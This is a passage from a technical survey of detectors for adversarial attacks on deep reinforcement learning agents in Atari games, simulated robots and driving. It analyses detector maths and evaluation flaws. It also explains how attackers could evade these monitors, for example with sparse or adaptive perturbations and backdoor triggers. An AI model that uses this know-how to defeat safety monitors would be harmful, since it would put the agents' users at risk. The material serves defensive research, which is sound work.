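4. If $s_t$ is above a threshold $H$, the detector raises an alarm and the agent acts on the predicted frame instead of the real one.

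The score runs from 0, when the probabilities are identical, to 2, when they don't overlap. Suppose a policy can move up, stay or move down, and it assigns these actions probabilities of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 for the predicted frame. If it assigns 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8 for the real frame, the score is 1.4. If it assigns 0.75, 0.15 and 0.1, the score is 0.1.

Comparing the predicted and observed frames pixel by pixel would be simpler, but predicted frames are never exact, and their errors could easily hide a perturbation of a few thousandths per pixel. The score instead compares the policy's action probabilities, where the perturbation has a larger effect because the attacker designed it to change the policy's output. The score ignores perturbations that don't change these probabilities, but they do no immediate harm.

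Lin and colleagues trained the prediction network only on unattacked frames. They recorded a million frames of each game from an agent that already played well, and made the agent choose a random action 30% of the time, which added situations that a good player would rarely get into. The network first learned to predict one step ahead, then three, then five.

The tests used five games: Pong, Seaquest, Freeway, Chopper Command and Ms. Pac-Man. The attacker used FGSM, its iterated version or a Carlini–Wagner attack. It attacked at each time step with a probability of one half and changed each pixel by at most 0.003. Only perturbations that changed the agent's action counted as attacks to detect. In all five games, visual foresight compared favourably with three detectors designed for image classifiers. One compares the policy's output before and after smoothing the image, another uses reconstruction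 error, as MagNet does, and the third measures how much the output varies when parts of the network are switched off at random.

Lin and colleagues report these results as precision-recall curves. The attacker attacked at half of all steps, so precision would be lower if attacks were rare. The curves also don't give a false positive rate that an engineer could use to plan a deployment.

During a long attack, the prediction network also receives altered frames. In three of the games, Lin and colleagues attacked 200 frames in a row, and the score still closely followed the start and end of each attack. They argue that the perturbations have little effect on the prediction network because the attacker computed them against the policy, which is a different network with a different task.

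Acting on the predicted frame kept the agent's score high even when the attacker altered a large share of the steps, whereas choosing a random action after each alarm did not. Having a predicted frame to act on is an advantage over a detector that can only reject an input, because the agent must act at every step of a game.

The method depends on accurate predictions. If the network predicts the wrong position for the ball, the policy may choose a different move for the predicted frame than for the actual one, and the score rises without an attack. Lin and colleagues tested this in Pong using versions of the prediction network saved at six stages of training, and the more accurate versions detected attacks better. They consider the method suitable for games and for robots in controlled surroundings, but not yet for open settings, where appearances vary widely and even the next moment is uncertain.

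### Attacks on the predictor

All of these tests used static attacks. Lin and colleagues give two reasons why an adaptive attacker might struggle. The attacker cannot rewrite frames the agent has already stored, so to mislead the prediction network it must start the attack several steps early. This gives the detector more chances to detect the attack. The attacker could also try to make the network predict a frame that misleads the policy, but in 2017 Lin and colleagues knew of no prediction network that could be made to do this.

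Later work makes this second argument less reassuring. *Toward Adversarially Robust World Models* (2026) studies attacks on world models, networks that learn how an environment changes in response to actions. The attacker knows the model's weights and may change each number in the observation by at most $\epsilon$. In a simulated task called Reacher, the attack shifts the model's internal representation towards that of a different state, so the agent plans from the wrong state. Attacking visual foresight would be harder, because the attacker would have to mislead the policy and the predictor in a coordinated way. Still, designers can no longer assume that the prediction will stay accurate under attack.

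Some agents learn their task with the help of a world model, which predicts what will happen next. *World Models for Anomaly Detection during Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Inference* (2025) proposes keeping this model running after training to detect when the agent's surroundings have become unfamiliar. The model predicts the next few time steps, and the detector then compares those predictions with what happened. The score is the prediction error itself rather than a difference between actions. The experiments took place in simulation and in the real world. Such a score should respond to many kinds of anomalies, but it may miss a perturbation that barely changes the observation.

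### Reconstructing a robot's sensor readings

*Defending Observation Attacks in Deep Reinforcement Learning via Detection and Denoising* (Xiong, Eappen and colleagues, 2022) defends simulated robots with two networks, without changing the policy itself. If a detector flags the latest observation as suspicious, a denoiser estimates the true observation.

The detector is a recurrent variational autoencoder. An autoencoder squeezes its input into a short code and then tries to rebuild the input from that code. If it has trained only on normal input, it tends to rebuild normal input well and anything else badly. This version handles an observation $o_t$ as follows:

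1. A gated recurrent unit (GRU), a network similar to an LSTM, combines $o_t$ with its memory of earlier observations.
2. Two further layers convert the result into the mean and variance of a normal distribution, and the detector draws a random code $z_t$ from it.
3. A second GRU, with its own memory, turns $z_t$ into a reconstruction $o'_t$.
4. The detector raises an alarm if $\|o_t-o'_t\|_\infty > C$, where $C$ is the threshold.

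This norm is the largest error in any one reading, so a single implausible joint angle is enough to trigger an alarm, even when all the other readings fit.

Training maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\log p(o_t\mid z_t,h^z_t)\big]-D_{KL}\big(q(z_t\mid o_t,h^o_t)\,\|\,p(z_t)\big),$$

where $h^o_t$ and $h^z_t$ are the memories of the two GRUs. The first term rewards accurate reconstruction. The second keeps the distribution of codes $q$ close to a reference distribution $p$, which limits how much detail about an unusual observation can pass through the code. $D_{KL}$ is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. The training data came from clean runs of 1,000 observations each: 10,000 runs for each of the three simpler robots and 20,000 for Ant and Humanoid.

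The denoiser has the same design but learns from attacks. It is trained to output the clean observation, whether its input is clean or altered. Xiong and colleagues generated the altered observations with two attacks. The "opposite attack" changes the policy's action as much as possible, and the "Q-function attack" looks for the observation that leads the policy to the action with the lowest estimated value. Both work on recorded observations, so engineers can collect the data without making a robot fall. By the definitions used here, the detector's score is unsupervised and the denoiser is supervised. However, the researchers also used attacks to tune the detector's threshold so that it would miss almost none of them.

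One weakness of this procedure is that the recordings show robots moving normally, whereas a robot under attack soon stumbles. The training data therefore contain no altered observations of a stumbling robot. The tests partly address this, because the attacks ran while the robots moved. The tests also included two attacks not used in training: the learned adversary of Zhang and colleagues, and an "enchanting attack", in which a planner works out a harmful series of actions and the attacker steers the policy towards them. The denoiser's average error on these was close to its error on the two attacks used in training.

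The attacker acted only when the agent's estimate of its future reward dropped below a set level, for instance when the robot was about to fall. The table gives the lowest average reward under any of the four attacks. TD3 is another reinforcement-learning algorithm; unlike PPO, it produces a policy that always takes the same action for a given observation.

| Robot and policy | No attack, with defence | Worst attack, no defence | Worst attack, with defence |
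|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, TD3 | 3,506 | 267 | 2,219 |
| Hopper, PPO | 3,201 | 217 | 2,615 |
| Walker2d, TD3 | 4,712 | 187 | 4,005 |
| Walker2d, PPO | 3,980 | −38 | 1,393 |
| HalfCheetah, TD3 | 8,935 | 1,017 | 8,174 |
| HalfCheetah, PPO | 7,634 | 274 | 3,765 |
| Ant, TD3 | 5,804 | −893 | 2,137 |
| Ant, PPO | 5,538 | −351 | 1,042 |
| Humanoid, TD3 | 5,438 | 420 | 4,042 |
| Humanoid, PPO | 4,429 | 396 | 1,695 |

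The defence helped in every case, but under the worst attack the share of clean reward that policies kept ranged from 91% for TD3 on HalfCheetah to 19% for PPO on Ant. Most of the remaining loss must come from imperfect repairs, since the detector missed less than 4% of attacked observations in every case.

On clean runs, the detector classified at least 95% of observations correctly for every robot and policy. The worst detector therefore gave false alarms on 5% of observations, or about 50 in a run of 1,000. Each false alarm replaces a correct observation with a reconstructed one. This reduces reward only slightly because the denoiser was also trained on clean input, and the defended policies kept between 91% and 100% of their original reward without an attack.

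False alarms were more common under attack. For the PPO policy on Hopper, Xiong and colleagues report an F1 score of 0.82 against the opposite attack and 0.88 against the learned adversary. F1 is $2PR/(P+R)$, where $P$ is precision and $R$ is recall. The detector caught nearly every altered observation in both cases, so the scores imply a precision of about 70% and 79%, which means roughly one alarm in four was false. In all other cases, F1 was above 0.94.

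### Was the adaptive test strong?

Xiong and colleagues also tested attackers who know about the defence. Such an attacker must evade the detector and find a perturbation that still misleads the policy after denoising. The largest loss was for the TD3 policy for Ant under the opposite attack, where the defended robot lost 28% of the reward it had earned under the corresponding static attack.

The other figures cast doubt on this apparently good result. The test covered ten policies and four attacks, and in 23 of these 40 combinations the robot earned more reward under the adaptive attack than under the static one. Since an adaptive attacker can fall back on the static attack, a competent one should do at least as much damage. Some of the small increases could be due to chance. The largest increase was 63%, for the opposite attack on Hopper's TD3 policy, and it would bring the reward from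 2,219 to about 3,617. That is slightly more than the defended robot earned with no attack, which means the attack had stopped working.

Xiong and colleagues attribute the increases to two difficulties for the attacker. The detector and denoiser draw random codes, so the attacker cannot predict their responses exactly, and the attacker must fool both the policy and the detector rather than the policy alone. Both points are fair, but randomness can also make a weak defence look strong. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* addresses this problem by averaging the attacker's gradient over many random draws. The published formulas for the adaptive attacks do not include this averaging.

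There is also an inconsistency in how the attacker treats the detector. Write $\hat o_t$ for the altered observation and $\operatorname{det}(\hat o_t)$ for its reconstruction. The detector raises an alarm when $\|\operatorname{det}(\hat o_t)-\hat o_t\|_\infty$ is large, so the attacker should make this number small, and the main text describes exactly that. The appendix, however, tells the attacker to *maximise*

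$$\|\operatorname{det}(\hat o_t)-o_t\|_\infty,$$

and the formulas for three of the four attacks follow this instruction. This quantity uses the clean observation $o_t$ in place of the altered one. As the two observations differ by at most $\epsilon$ in any reading, the two quantities also differ by at most $\epsilon$, and making one very large makes the other large as well. An attacker who followed the appendix would be helping the detector. The experiments may have used the correct sign despite the printed formulas, but the paper leaves this open.

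The learned adversary avoids the problem because it trains against the whole defended system, with no separate term for the detector. The largest loss it caused was 16%. But the reward rose in five of its ten tests too, so its training may also have fallen short. The 28% figure is best read as the damage these particular attacks did, not as a reliable limit on what a better attacker could do.

### Counting which action follows which

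A detector can also ignore the observations altogether. Tekgul, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Real-time Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies*, noticed that an agent tends to follow one action with another in much the same proportions from episode to episode, and that attacks disturb this pattern. Their action distribution divergence detector (AD3) works in three stages:

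1. The agent plays 12 clean episodes. The detector counts how often each action follows each other action and converts the counts into probabilities $p(b\mid a)$, the chance that action $b$ comes next after action $a$.
2. The agent plays another 24 clean episodes. At each step after a starting period, the detector computes the same probabilities for the episode so far, $q(b\mid a)$, and measures their KL divergence from $p$. A high percentile of these values becomes the threshold.
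3. In use, the detector keeps computing the divergence for the current episode. It raises an alarm if the divergence exceeds the threshold during most or all of a fixed window of steps.

If $w(a)$ is the share of steps at which the previous action was $a$, one can write the divergence as

$$D=\sum_a w(a)\sum_b q(b\mid a)\,\ln\frac{q(b\mid a)}{p(b\mid a)} .$$

Take an agent with only two actions, up and down. In clean runs, it repeats its last action 90% of the time and switches 10% of the time, whichever action came last. In a new clean episode, it happens to switch 12% of the time. The divergence is

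$$0.88\,\ln\frac{0.88}{0.90}+0.12\,\ln\frac{0.12}{0.10}\approx 0.002 .$$

Now suppose an attacker makes the agent dither, so that it switches half the time:

$$0.5\,\ln\frac{0.5}{0.9}+0.5\,\ln\frac{0.5}{0.1}\approx 0.51 .$$

Any threshold between these values separates the two episodes, and 0.02 would leave a comfortable margin on both sides.

The same example shows why sparse attacks go undetected. If the attacker attacks at only one step in ten, the overall rate of switching might rise from 10% to 14%, giving a divergence of about 0.008, well below the threshold. Making a tenth as many attacks reduces the score by a factor of more than sixty, because for small changes the KL divergence grows with the square of the change.

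Short episodes cause the opposite problem. After ten steps, about 7% of clean episodes will contain three or more switches by chance, and three switches in ten steps already give a divergence of 0.15. The detector therefore has to wait until the proportions settle. It has to wait longer for an agent with six actions, because it must estimate 30 independent probabilities instead of two.

Tekgul and colleagues tested AD3 against five attacks in Pong, Freeway and Breakout, with three differently trained agents per game and an $\epsilon$ of 0.01. FGSM computes a new perturbation for every observation, while the other four attacks add a fixed pattern. OSFW averages the gradient over the first observations of an episode to make a pattern for the rest of it, and OSFW(U) computes one pattern for all episodes. UAP-S and UAP-O search in advance for a pattern that changes the action on nearly every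 recorded observation. UAP-O adds the same pattern to each of the four stacked frames, whereas UAP-S can treat each frame differently. Adding a fixed pattern takes about 0.03 milliseconds, so the attacker can easily keep up with the game.

In Pong, the detector had perfect precision and recall against every attack on every agent. It was also perfect in 12 of 15 cases in Freeway. These are the weaker results in Freeway and a selection from Breakout:

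| Game and agent | Attack | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway, DQN | FGSM | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| Freeway, PPO | OSFW | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Freeway, PPO | OSFW(U) | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Breakout, A2C | UAP-S | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| Breakout, DQN | the other four attacks | 0.7 | 1.0 |
| Breakout, DQN | OSFW(U) | 0.2 | 0.2 |

A2C is a third training algorithm. Each figure is based on only ten episodes, so a single episode can change it noticeably. If the detector caught all ten attacked episodes, a precision of 0.7 corresponds to about four false alarms. The researchers chose the detector's settings, including the threshold percentile, by comparing results on attacks, so the figures probably overstate the detector's performance somewhat.

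The missed attacks in Freeway changed few of the agent's actions, as few as 20% to 30% in some episodes. Some were also fairly harmless, such as OSFW(U) against the PPO agent, whose score remained high. In Breakout, an agent under attack can lose within 112 steps, but the detector ignored the first 60 steps and then judged a window of 40, so it could hardly raise an alarm before step 100. In Pong, it ignored the first 400 steps and used a window of 200. At 15 decisions a second, an alarm would take about 40 seconds from the start of the game. This delay is acceptable in Pong, where a game is long and a lost point is not a disaster, but it would not be acceptable in a car.

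Tekgul and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who knows about AD3 could attack less often, but argue that this would also make the attack less effective. Whether it would depends on the task and the timing. In tests by Xiong and colleagues, the attacker waited until the robot was vulnerable, and a driving agent may need only one wrong decision to crash. Tekgul and colleagues leave to future work attacks that use a few perturbations to steer an agent into a chosen state.

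AD3 also does not provide a better action after it raises an alarm. For games with a clear losing outcome, the researchers suggest suspending the episode. If a suspended game of Pong does not count as a loss, the DQN agent lost none of its games under attack. But an attacker who only wants to stop the agent from working would then succeed by setting off the alarm. The researchers therefore recommend combining AD3 with a defence that preserves the agent's reward, though they found one such defence, visual foresight, unreliable against some of the fixed patterns.

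### Learning from activations and transitions

AD3 needs hundreds of steps because it learns from actions alone. The policy network's activations contain far more information about a single step, and the network computes them anyway. In *Detecting Attacks against Deep Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2023), Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues used these activations to protect a simulated car on a highway. The car observes the positions and speeds of nearby vehicles, and its policy has two layers of 256 units, so the detector receives 512 numbers per step. They trained it on only 500 clean samples, each from a random step of a different episode.

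Three attacks forced the car to brake constantly, accelerate constantly, or keep changing lanes. The researchers tested eleven standard outlier-detection methods, none trained on attacks. At the largest perturbation budget tested, an $L_2$ norm of 3.0, eight methods reached an AUC of 1.00 against all three attacks, and the weakest reached 0.90. The largest perturbations are the easiest to detect, so these AUCs are weak evidence of how well the methods detect smaller ones.

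Pintor and colleagues then ran one of the best methods on the road with a false positive rate of 10%, and report that it prevented crashes by stopping the car in the emergency lane after an alarm. The detector checks every step of a drive, and a drive lasts up to 40 steps. If false alarms occurred independently, a full-length clean drive would have a 98.5% chance of at least one false alarm. Successive steps resemble each other, so the true figure is probably lower, but a car that stops this readily would avoid many crashes even with a poor detector. The paper gives no count of clean drives that the detector interrupted.

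In *Clustering-based attack detection for adversarial reinforcement learning*, Majadas, García and Fernández (2024) trained their detector on transitions, each consisting of a state, the agent's action, the next state and the reward. In their example, an agent in a three-by-three grid moves up from the bottom row to the middle row, but the attacker makes it perceive the top row instead. The top row is a normal position, so a detector that checks single states would miss the attack, but one that checks transitions can detect it because a single move never covers two rows.

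They collected about 25,000 clean transitions for each of four simple tasks and sorted them into as many as 1,024 clusters with k-means, an algorithm that groups nearby points around central points. The detector measures the distance from a new transition to the nearest centre and raises an alarm if it exceeds that cluster's radius. In the main test with these radii, the reported accuracy was between 0.84 and 1.00 in a grid world and between 0.61 and 0.80 in mountain car, where an underpowered car rocks back and forth to climb a hill. The mountain car state has only two numbers, which change little from step to step, so small alterations are hard to tell from normal motion.

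The radius is the *average* distance of a cluster's members from its centre. In a task with continuous readings, a considerable share of the clean transitions used for training must lie further out than that, so the rule will flag many of them. The grid world avoids this problem because it has so few distinct transitions that almost every one can have its own cluster. For the other tasks, an engineer would need a larger radius and would then detect fewer attacks.

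Majadas and colleagues also found that a detector can keep raising false alarms after an attack stops. If the attack has pushed the agent into an unfamiliar part of the task, its observations look nothing like those in the clean runs, so the detector keeps flagging them. These alarms are false in the sense that nobody is altering the current observations, but they correctly show that the agent is in a situation it has not learned to handle. Majadas and colleagues suggest letting the agent explore more while collecting clean data, much as Lin and colleagues did with random actions.

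### Learning from whole trajectories

*PolicyGuard* trains its detector on 20,000 episodes of at most 200 steps, played by the suspect agent in a clean environment. A recurrent network condenses the observations and actions into a summary, and a Gaussian process learns to predict the final reward from this summary. A Gaussian process is a statistical model that gives a variance with each prediction, and the variance tends to grow as the input gets further from the training data. *PolicyGuard* uses this variance as the detection score, so a high score means that the agent is behaving differently from how it did in the clean environment.

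The recurrent network needs complete episodes, but the detector has to raise an alarm while the episode is still running. *PolicyGuard* therefore joins the steps observed so far to the endings of recorded episodes, computes the variance for each combination, and averages the middle half of the values. Performance levelled off at about 64 endings. The average AUC was 0.856 for backdoor triggers in the observation and 0.859 for triggers in an opponent's actions. Against one recent backdoor attack, the detector caught 75% of the affected steps in Pong and 80% in Breakout, with a false positive rate of about 10% in both.

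A theorem in the paper states that affected steps have a higher expected score than clean ones, but its proof assumes that the network places the affected steps further from the clean data. That is most of what needs proving, so the support for the method comes from the experiments. These were all in simulation, and the triggers in the observation were small patches of random pixels that the agent had learned to respond to. The experiments did not test *PolicyGuard* on perturbations optimised against an ordinary policy. When the researchers added random noise to the observations, detection performance changed little at small magnitudes but dropped sharply once the noise exceeded 0.2.

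## Detecting an attack by the curvature of the policy's loss

Most detectors that learn normal behaviour need many recorded observations, and some need a second network. In *Detecting Adversarial Directions in Deep Reinforcement Learning to Make Robust Decisions* (2023), Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen proposed a detector that needs no training. It measures the policy's loss around the current observation and checks for traces left by the attacker's calculation.

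Identification of Non-Robust Directions (INRD) relies on a difference in how clean and attacked observations arise. Training adjusts the policy's weights to work well across all the observations the agent meets, so it does not fit them closely to any single one. An attacker keeps the weights fixed and searches near one observation for a point where the policy prefers a wrong action. This search tends to stop only where the loss has a particular shape.

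### Slope and curvature in one dimension

Suppose an observation is a single number $x$, and near the current observation, $x=0$, the loss is

$$J(x) = 1 + 2x - 3x^2 .$$

At $x=0$ the loss is 1 and its slope is 2. A straight line with that slope would reach 1.2 at $x=0.1$, but the actual loss there is 1.17, because the slope falls as $x$ increases. Curvature is the rate at which the slope changes, here $-6$. The loss bends downwards where curvature is negative and upwards where it is positive.

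The gap between the actual and predicted loss is $-0.03$, which equals $\tfrac12 \times (-6) \times 0.1^2$. One can therefore estimate curvature without computing a second derivative, by taking a small step and comparing the actual loss with the straight-line prediction.

With many inputs, the gradient contains the slope for each input, and the Hessian $H$ is a table with one second derivative for each pair of inputs. The curvature along a direction $v$ of length 1 is $v^\top H v$. The lowest curvature in any direction is the Hessian's smallest eigenvalue, $\lambda_{\min}$.

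An Atari observation has 28,224 numbers, so its Hessian has almost 800 million entries, far too many to compute at every step of a game. *Attack-Agnostic Adversarial Detection* (2022) describes the same problem for small colour photographs, whose Hessians have about 9.4 million entries. Its detector summarises the overall size of each Hessian in one number, and does the same for several layers of the network. An earlier image detector, in *Classification regions of deep neural networks* (2017), used the average curvature of the boundary between classes instead of the curvature of the loss.

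### Testing an observation with random noise

INRD has a simple version that adds random noise to the observation. It builds on image detectors such as the odds test, which Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann introduced in *The Odds are Odd* (2019). For an image that the network assigns to class $y$, the odds test works as follows:

1. For every other class $z$, compute the log-odds $f_z(x)-f_y(x)$, the difference between the network's raw outputs for the two classes.
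2. Add random noise to many copies of the image and average the resulting change in the log-odds.
3. Subtract the average change for clean images of class $y$ and divide by the standard deviation, because some pairs of classes are easier to confuse than others.
4. Raise an alarm if the result for any $z$ exceeds the threshold for that pair of classes.

Adding noise to a typical clean image barely changes its log-odds. On an attacked image, noise partly undoes the attack and moves the log-odds back towards the true class. The shift is rarely large enough to correct the prediction, but its direction reveals the attack and suggests the original class.

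On ImageNet, the test detected at least 99.6% of PGD attacks on each of five networks, with false positive rates between 0.3% and 1.9%. On CIFAR10 it detected 91.6% of Carlini–Wagner attacks, with a false positive rate of 4.8%. Roth and colleagues calibrated the test on $L_\infty$ attacks and say they could probably have improved the Carlini–Wagner result by calibrating on $L_2$ attacks.

The first-order version of INRD applies noise to a policy's loss. With $a^*$ again the policy's preferred action and $J(x;a) = -\log \pi(a\mid x)$, the score is

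$$\mathcal K(x) = J(x+\eta;\,a^*) - J(x;\,a^*),$$

where $\eta$ is a small random change drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation $h$ for each pixel. An engineer records the mean and standard deviation of this score over a clean run, and the detector then flags any observation whose score is at least $t$ standard deviations from the mean. The choice of $t$ sets the false positive rate.

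If the loss were linear, this score would average zero for both clean and attacked observations, and only its spread could differ. Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen found that the averages differed, so the loss cannot be linear. Including curvature gives an average of about $\tfrac12 h^2\operatorname{tr}(H)$, where $\operatorname{tr}(H)$ is the sum of the Hessian's eigenvalues. The noise score therefore contains information about curvature, but it mixes all 28,224 directions, and the slope adds random variation.

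This mixing matters because curvature is very uneven across directions. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, in *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa* (2018), found that the loss of image classifiers curves strongly in only a few directions. In the extreme case where one direction contained all the curvature, the effect of curvature would be 28,224 times as large for a step in that direction as for an average random step of the same length.

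### Taking one step along the gradient

The second-order version of INRD chooses its direction from the gradient and subtracts the straight-line prediction. Its step and score are

$$\eta = h\,\frac{\operatorname{sign}(\nabla_x J(x;a^*))}{\|\nabla_x J(x;a^*)\|_2},$$

$$\mathcal L(x) = J(x+\eta;\,a^*) - J(x;\,a^*) - \nabla_x J(x;a^*)\cdot\eta .$$

Before use, an engineer runs the agent without an attack and records the mean $\bar{\mathcal L}$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of the score, separately for each game. For each new observation, the detector then does the following:

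1. Evaluate the policy, note its preferred action $a^*$ and compute the loss.
2. Compute the gradient of that loss with respect to the observation.
3. Take the step $\eta$ and evaluate the policy again, keeping the same $a^*$ in the loss.
4. Subtract the straight-line prediction to get $\mathcal L(x)$.
5. Raise an alarm if $|\mathcal L(x)-\bar{\mathcal L}| > t\sigma$.

Computing the score takes one gradient calculation and two policy evaluations. The score comes from the policy alone, and the comparison values come from the clean run, so INRD is an unsupervised defence.

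For a small step, the loss is approximately

$$J(x+\eta;a^*) \approx J(x;a^*) + \nabla_x J(x;a^*)\cdot\eta + \tfrac12\,\eta^\top H\eta ,$$

so $\mathcal L(x) \approx \tfrac12\,\eta^\top H\eta$. Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen leave out the factor of ½ in their version of this expansion, which makes their estimate of the score twice as large as it should be. The omission has no effect on detection, because the algorithm computes the score directly from the two losses and the gradient.

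The researchers would ideally step in the direction of the most negative curvature, but they use the sign of the gradient instead because it takes less computation. Results from Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues partly support this choice. On CIFAR10, they found an average alignment of 0.43 between the gradient and the direction of largest positive curvature, on a scale where 1 means parallel, compared with about 0.02 for two random directions. A step along the gradient is therefore likely to reveal curvature, but not necessarily the most negative curvature, which they did not measure.

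Dividing by the length of the gradient makes the step longer where the loss is flatter, so the score depends on the policy's confidence as well as on curvature. For a policy with two actions whose raw outputs are linear in the observation, the score for a small step is proportional to $p/(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability of the preferred action. The score is therefore 66 times as large at $p=0.99$ as at $p=0.6$. Real policies are not linear, so this ratio is only an illustration.

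*Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning produces a flatter loss and smaller gradients than supervised learning. INRD would therefore take longer steps on a network trained with reinforcement learning, so curvature measurements from ordinary image classifiers only roughly indicate how INRD behaves on policies.

### Why a finished search limits negative curvature

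Suppose the attacker wants the policy to take action $b$ and looks for an observation $x'$ that minimises

$$f(x') = J(x';b) + D(x'),$$

where $D$ is a convex penalty that grows with the distance from the clean observation $x$. In one dimension, the penalty could be $D(x')=\tfrac c2(x'-x)^2$, which has curvature $c$ everywhere. If $c=2$ and the loss has curvature $-6$, their sum has curvature $-4$. The search cannot have finished at such a point, because a small move in at least one direction would reduce $f$.

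Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen prove the same for any number of dimensions. Assume that $f$ has a local minimum at $x^*$, that both parts of $f$ have second derivatives there, and that no eigenvalue of the penalty's Hessian exceeds $c$. Then

$$\lambda_{\min}\big(\nabla^2 J(x^*;b)\big) \ge -c .$$

To prove it, let $v$ be a direction of length 1 along which the loss has its smallest curvature. At a local minimum, $f$ cannot have negative curvature in any direction, so

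$$0 \le v^\top\nabla^2 f(x^*)v = v^\top\nabla^2 J(x^*;b)v + v^\top\nabla^2 D(x^*)v \le \lambda_{\min}\big(\nabla^2 J(x^*;b)\big) + c .$$

Subtracting $c$ from both ends gives the result.

The slope of $f$ must also be zero at the minimum, so $\nabla J(x^*;b) = -\nabla D(x^*)$. The penalty increases away from the clean observation, so the loss for the attacker's action increases towards it. INRD's step along the sign of the gradient therefore leads roughly back towards the clean observation, although the detector isn't given that observation.

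The proposition applies to INRD only if the attack succeeds. The attacker minimises the loss for action $b$, whereas the detector measures the loss for whichever action the policy now ranks highest. A successful attack makes that action $b$, so the two losses are the same. Otherwise, the proposition does not limit the curvature of the loss that the detector measures.

This limit does not apply to random noise, because the noise is not chosen by searching for a minimum. A noisy observation can have curvature as negative as a clean one. INRD should therefore be better at detecting optimised attacks than at detecting altered observations in general, and it could miss a faulty camera. The researchers' comparison across the seven games includes only optimised attacks, so it does not test this prediction.

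Many real attacks do not meet the assumptions exactly. FGSM takes a single step, so it may not reach a minimum. An attack with a fixed budget $\epsilon$ may stop at the edge of the budget while the loss is still falling, and the curvature there can be strongly negative. Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen acknowledge that attacks break their assumption but argue that limiting the distance has a similar effect to penalising it.

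The proposition also sets no upper limit on the scores of clean observations, which must usually be lower than those of attacked ones for the detector to work. The researchers point out that training optimises the weights and so imposes no minimum curvature with respect to the observation. Clean observations could therefore have strongly negative curvature, but only experiments can show whether they do.

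### Networks made of linear pieces

Standard Atari networks present a difficulty for this theory because they use rectified linear units (ReLUs), which pass positive numbers through unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. Yao, Gholami and colleagues, in *Hessian-based Analysis of Large Batch Training and Robustness to Adversaries* (2018), proved that the loss of such a network has no negative curvature with respect to its input at almost any point. Singla, Wallace and colleagues derived the exact Hessian in *Understanding Impacts of High-Order Loss Approximations and Features in Deep Learning Interpretation* (2019):

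$$H = W\big(\operatorname{diag}(p)-pp^\top\big)W^\top .$$

Here $p$ lists the output probabilities, and $W$ contains the slopes of the raw outputs. A ReLU network is linear within a small region around almost any input, and the loss is a convex function of the network's raw outputs. Both clean and attacked observations therefore satisfy $\lambda_{\min}\ge 0$, so a lower limit of $-c$ cannot separate them.

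Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen found that scores on clean observations were generally negative. If the policy uses ReLUs, this must be because the detector's step crosses from one linear region into another, where the slope can suddenly drop. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues similarly note that, in their own measurements, a finite step captures changes in the loss that the curvature at a single point misses.

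The proof can be adapted to finite steps. Suppose that $x^*$ minimises $f$ over every point within the length of the detector's step, and that the loss has a gradient at $x^*$. The penalty's curvature is at most $c$, so

$$J(x^*+\eta;b)-J(x^*;b) \ge D(x^*)-D(x^*+\eta) \ge -\nabla D(x^*)\cdot\eta-\tfrac c2\|\eta\|_2^2 .$$

Substituting $\nabla J(x^*;b)=-\nabla D(x^*)$ gives

$$\mathcal L(x^*) \ge -\tfrac c2\|\eta\|_2^2 .$$

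This argument applies to the score itself and does not require the policy's Hessian, so sudden changes of slope along the step are not a problem. But it assumes that the attacker has found the best point within a whole neighbourhood, which becomes less likely as the detector's step gets longer.

Experiments on other networks also suggest that attacked inputs have higher curvature. *Analysis of Random Perturbations for Robust Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020) found that the Hessian's eigenvalues were on average about ten times as high for attacked images as for originals, and attributed the sensitivity of attacked images to the optimisation that produced them. In *Detecting Adversarial Samples through Sharpness of Loss Landscape*, Zheng, Dou and colleagues found attacked samples in steep, narrow minima of the loss and normal samples in flatter areas.

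### Detection rates in seven Atari games

Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen tested both versions of INRD and the odds test on agents trained with a variant of DQN to play Riverraid, RoadRunner, Alien, Seaquest, Boxing, Pong and Robotank. The table gives the lowest and highest true positive rates across the seven games at a false positive rate of 1%.

| Attack | Second-order INRD | First-order INRD | Odds test |
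|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 0.994–1.000 | 0.413–0.990 | 0.264–0.911 |
| Iterated FGSM with momentum | 0.910–1.000 | 0.470–0.991 | 0.499–0.929 |
| Nesterov momentum | 0.865–1.000 | 0.574–0.997 | 0.517–0.925 |
| DeepFool | 0.860–0.996 | 0.268–0.936 | 0.234–0.611 |
| Carlini–Wagner | 0.713–0.988 | 0.119–0.785 | 0.004–0.118 |
| Elastic net | 0.687–0.943 | 0.212–0.743 | 0.014–0.210 |

The two momentum attacks carry over part of each step's direction into the next. The elastic-net attack adds an $L_1$ penalty to the Carlini–Wagner attack, so that it changes fewer pixels.

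Second-order INRD detected almost every FGSM attack, and its detection rate for the two momentum attacks fell below 95% only in Boxing. It had the highest detection rate in 40 of the 42 combinations of game and attack, and first-order INRD did slightly better in the other two, the Nesterov attack in Alien and in Seaquest.

The odds test almost completely failed against Carlini–Wagner attacks. In Seaquest it flagged only 0.4% of attacked observations, less than the 1% of clean observations it flagged by mistake. Its much better result on CIFAR10 was for image classifiers at a 4.8% false positive rate, so the two results are not directly comparable. The gap between the odds test and second-order INRD also depends on the threshold. In Robotank, the odds test detected FGSM, momentum and DeepFool attacks nearly as well as second-order INRD, but only at high false positive rates.

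Carlini–Wagner and elastic-net attacks are the hardest to detect, which doesn't fit the theory neatly, since they explicitly combine a loss with a distance penalty, as the proposition assumes. This may be because the attacker's settings make the limit on curvature too loose. If the Carlini–Wagner attack multiplies the loss by a weight $w$ and adds the squared distance, dividing by $w$ shows that $c=2/w$. A weight of 10 rules out curvature below $-0.2$, but a weight of 0.5 only rules out curvature below $-4$. An attacker who looks for the smallest successful change uses a small weight, which makes the limit loose. For the elastic-net attack, the $L_1$ penalty has a sharp corner at every unchanged pixel, so no finite $c$ covers all directions.

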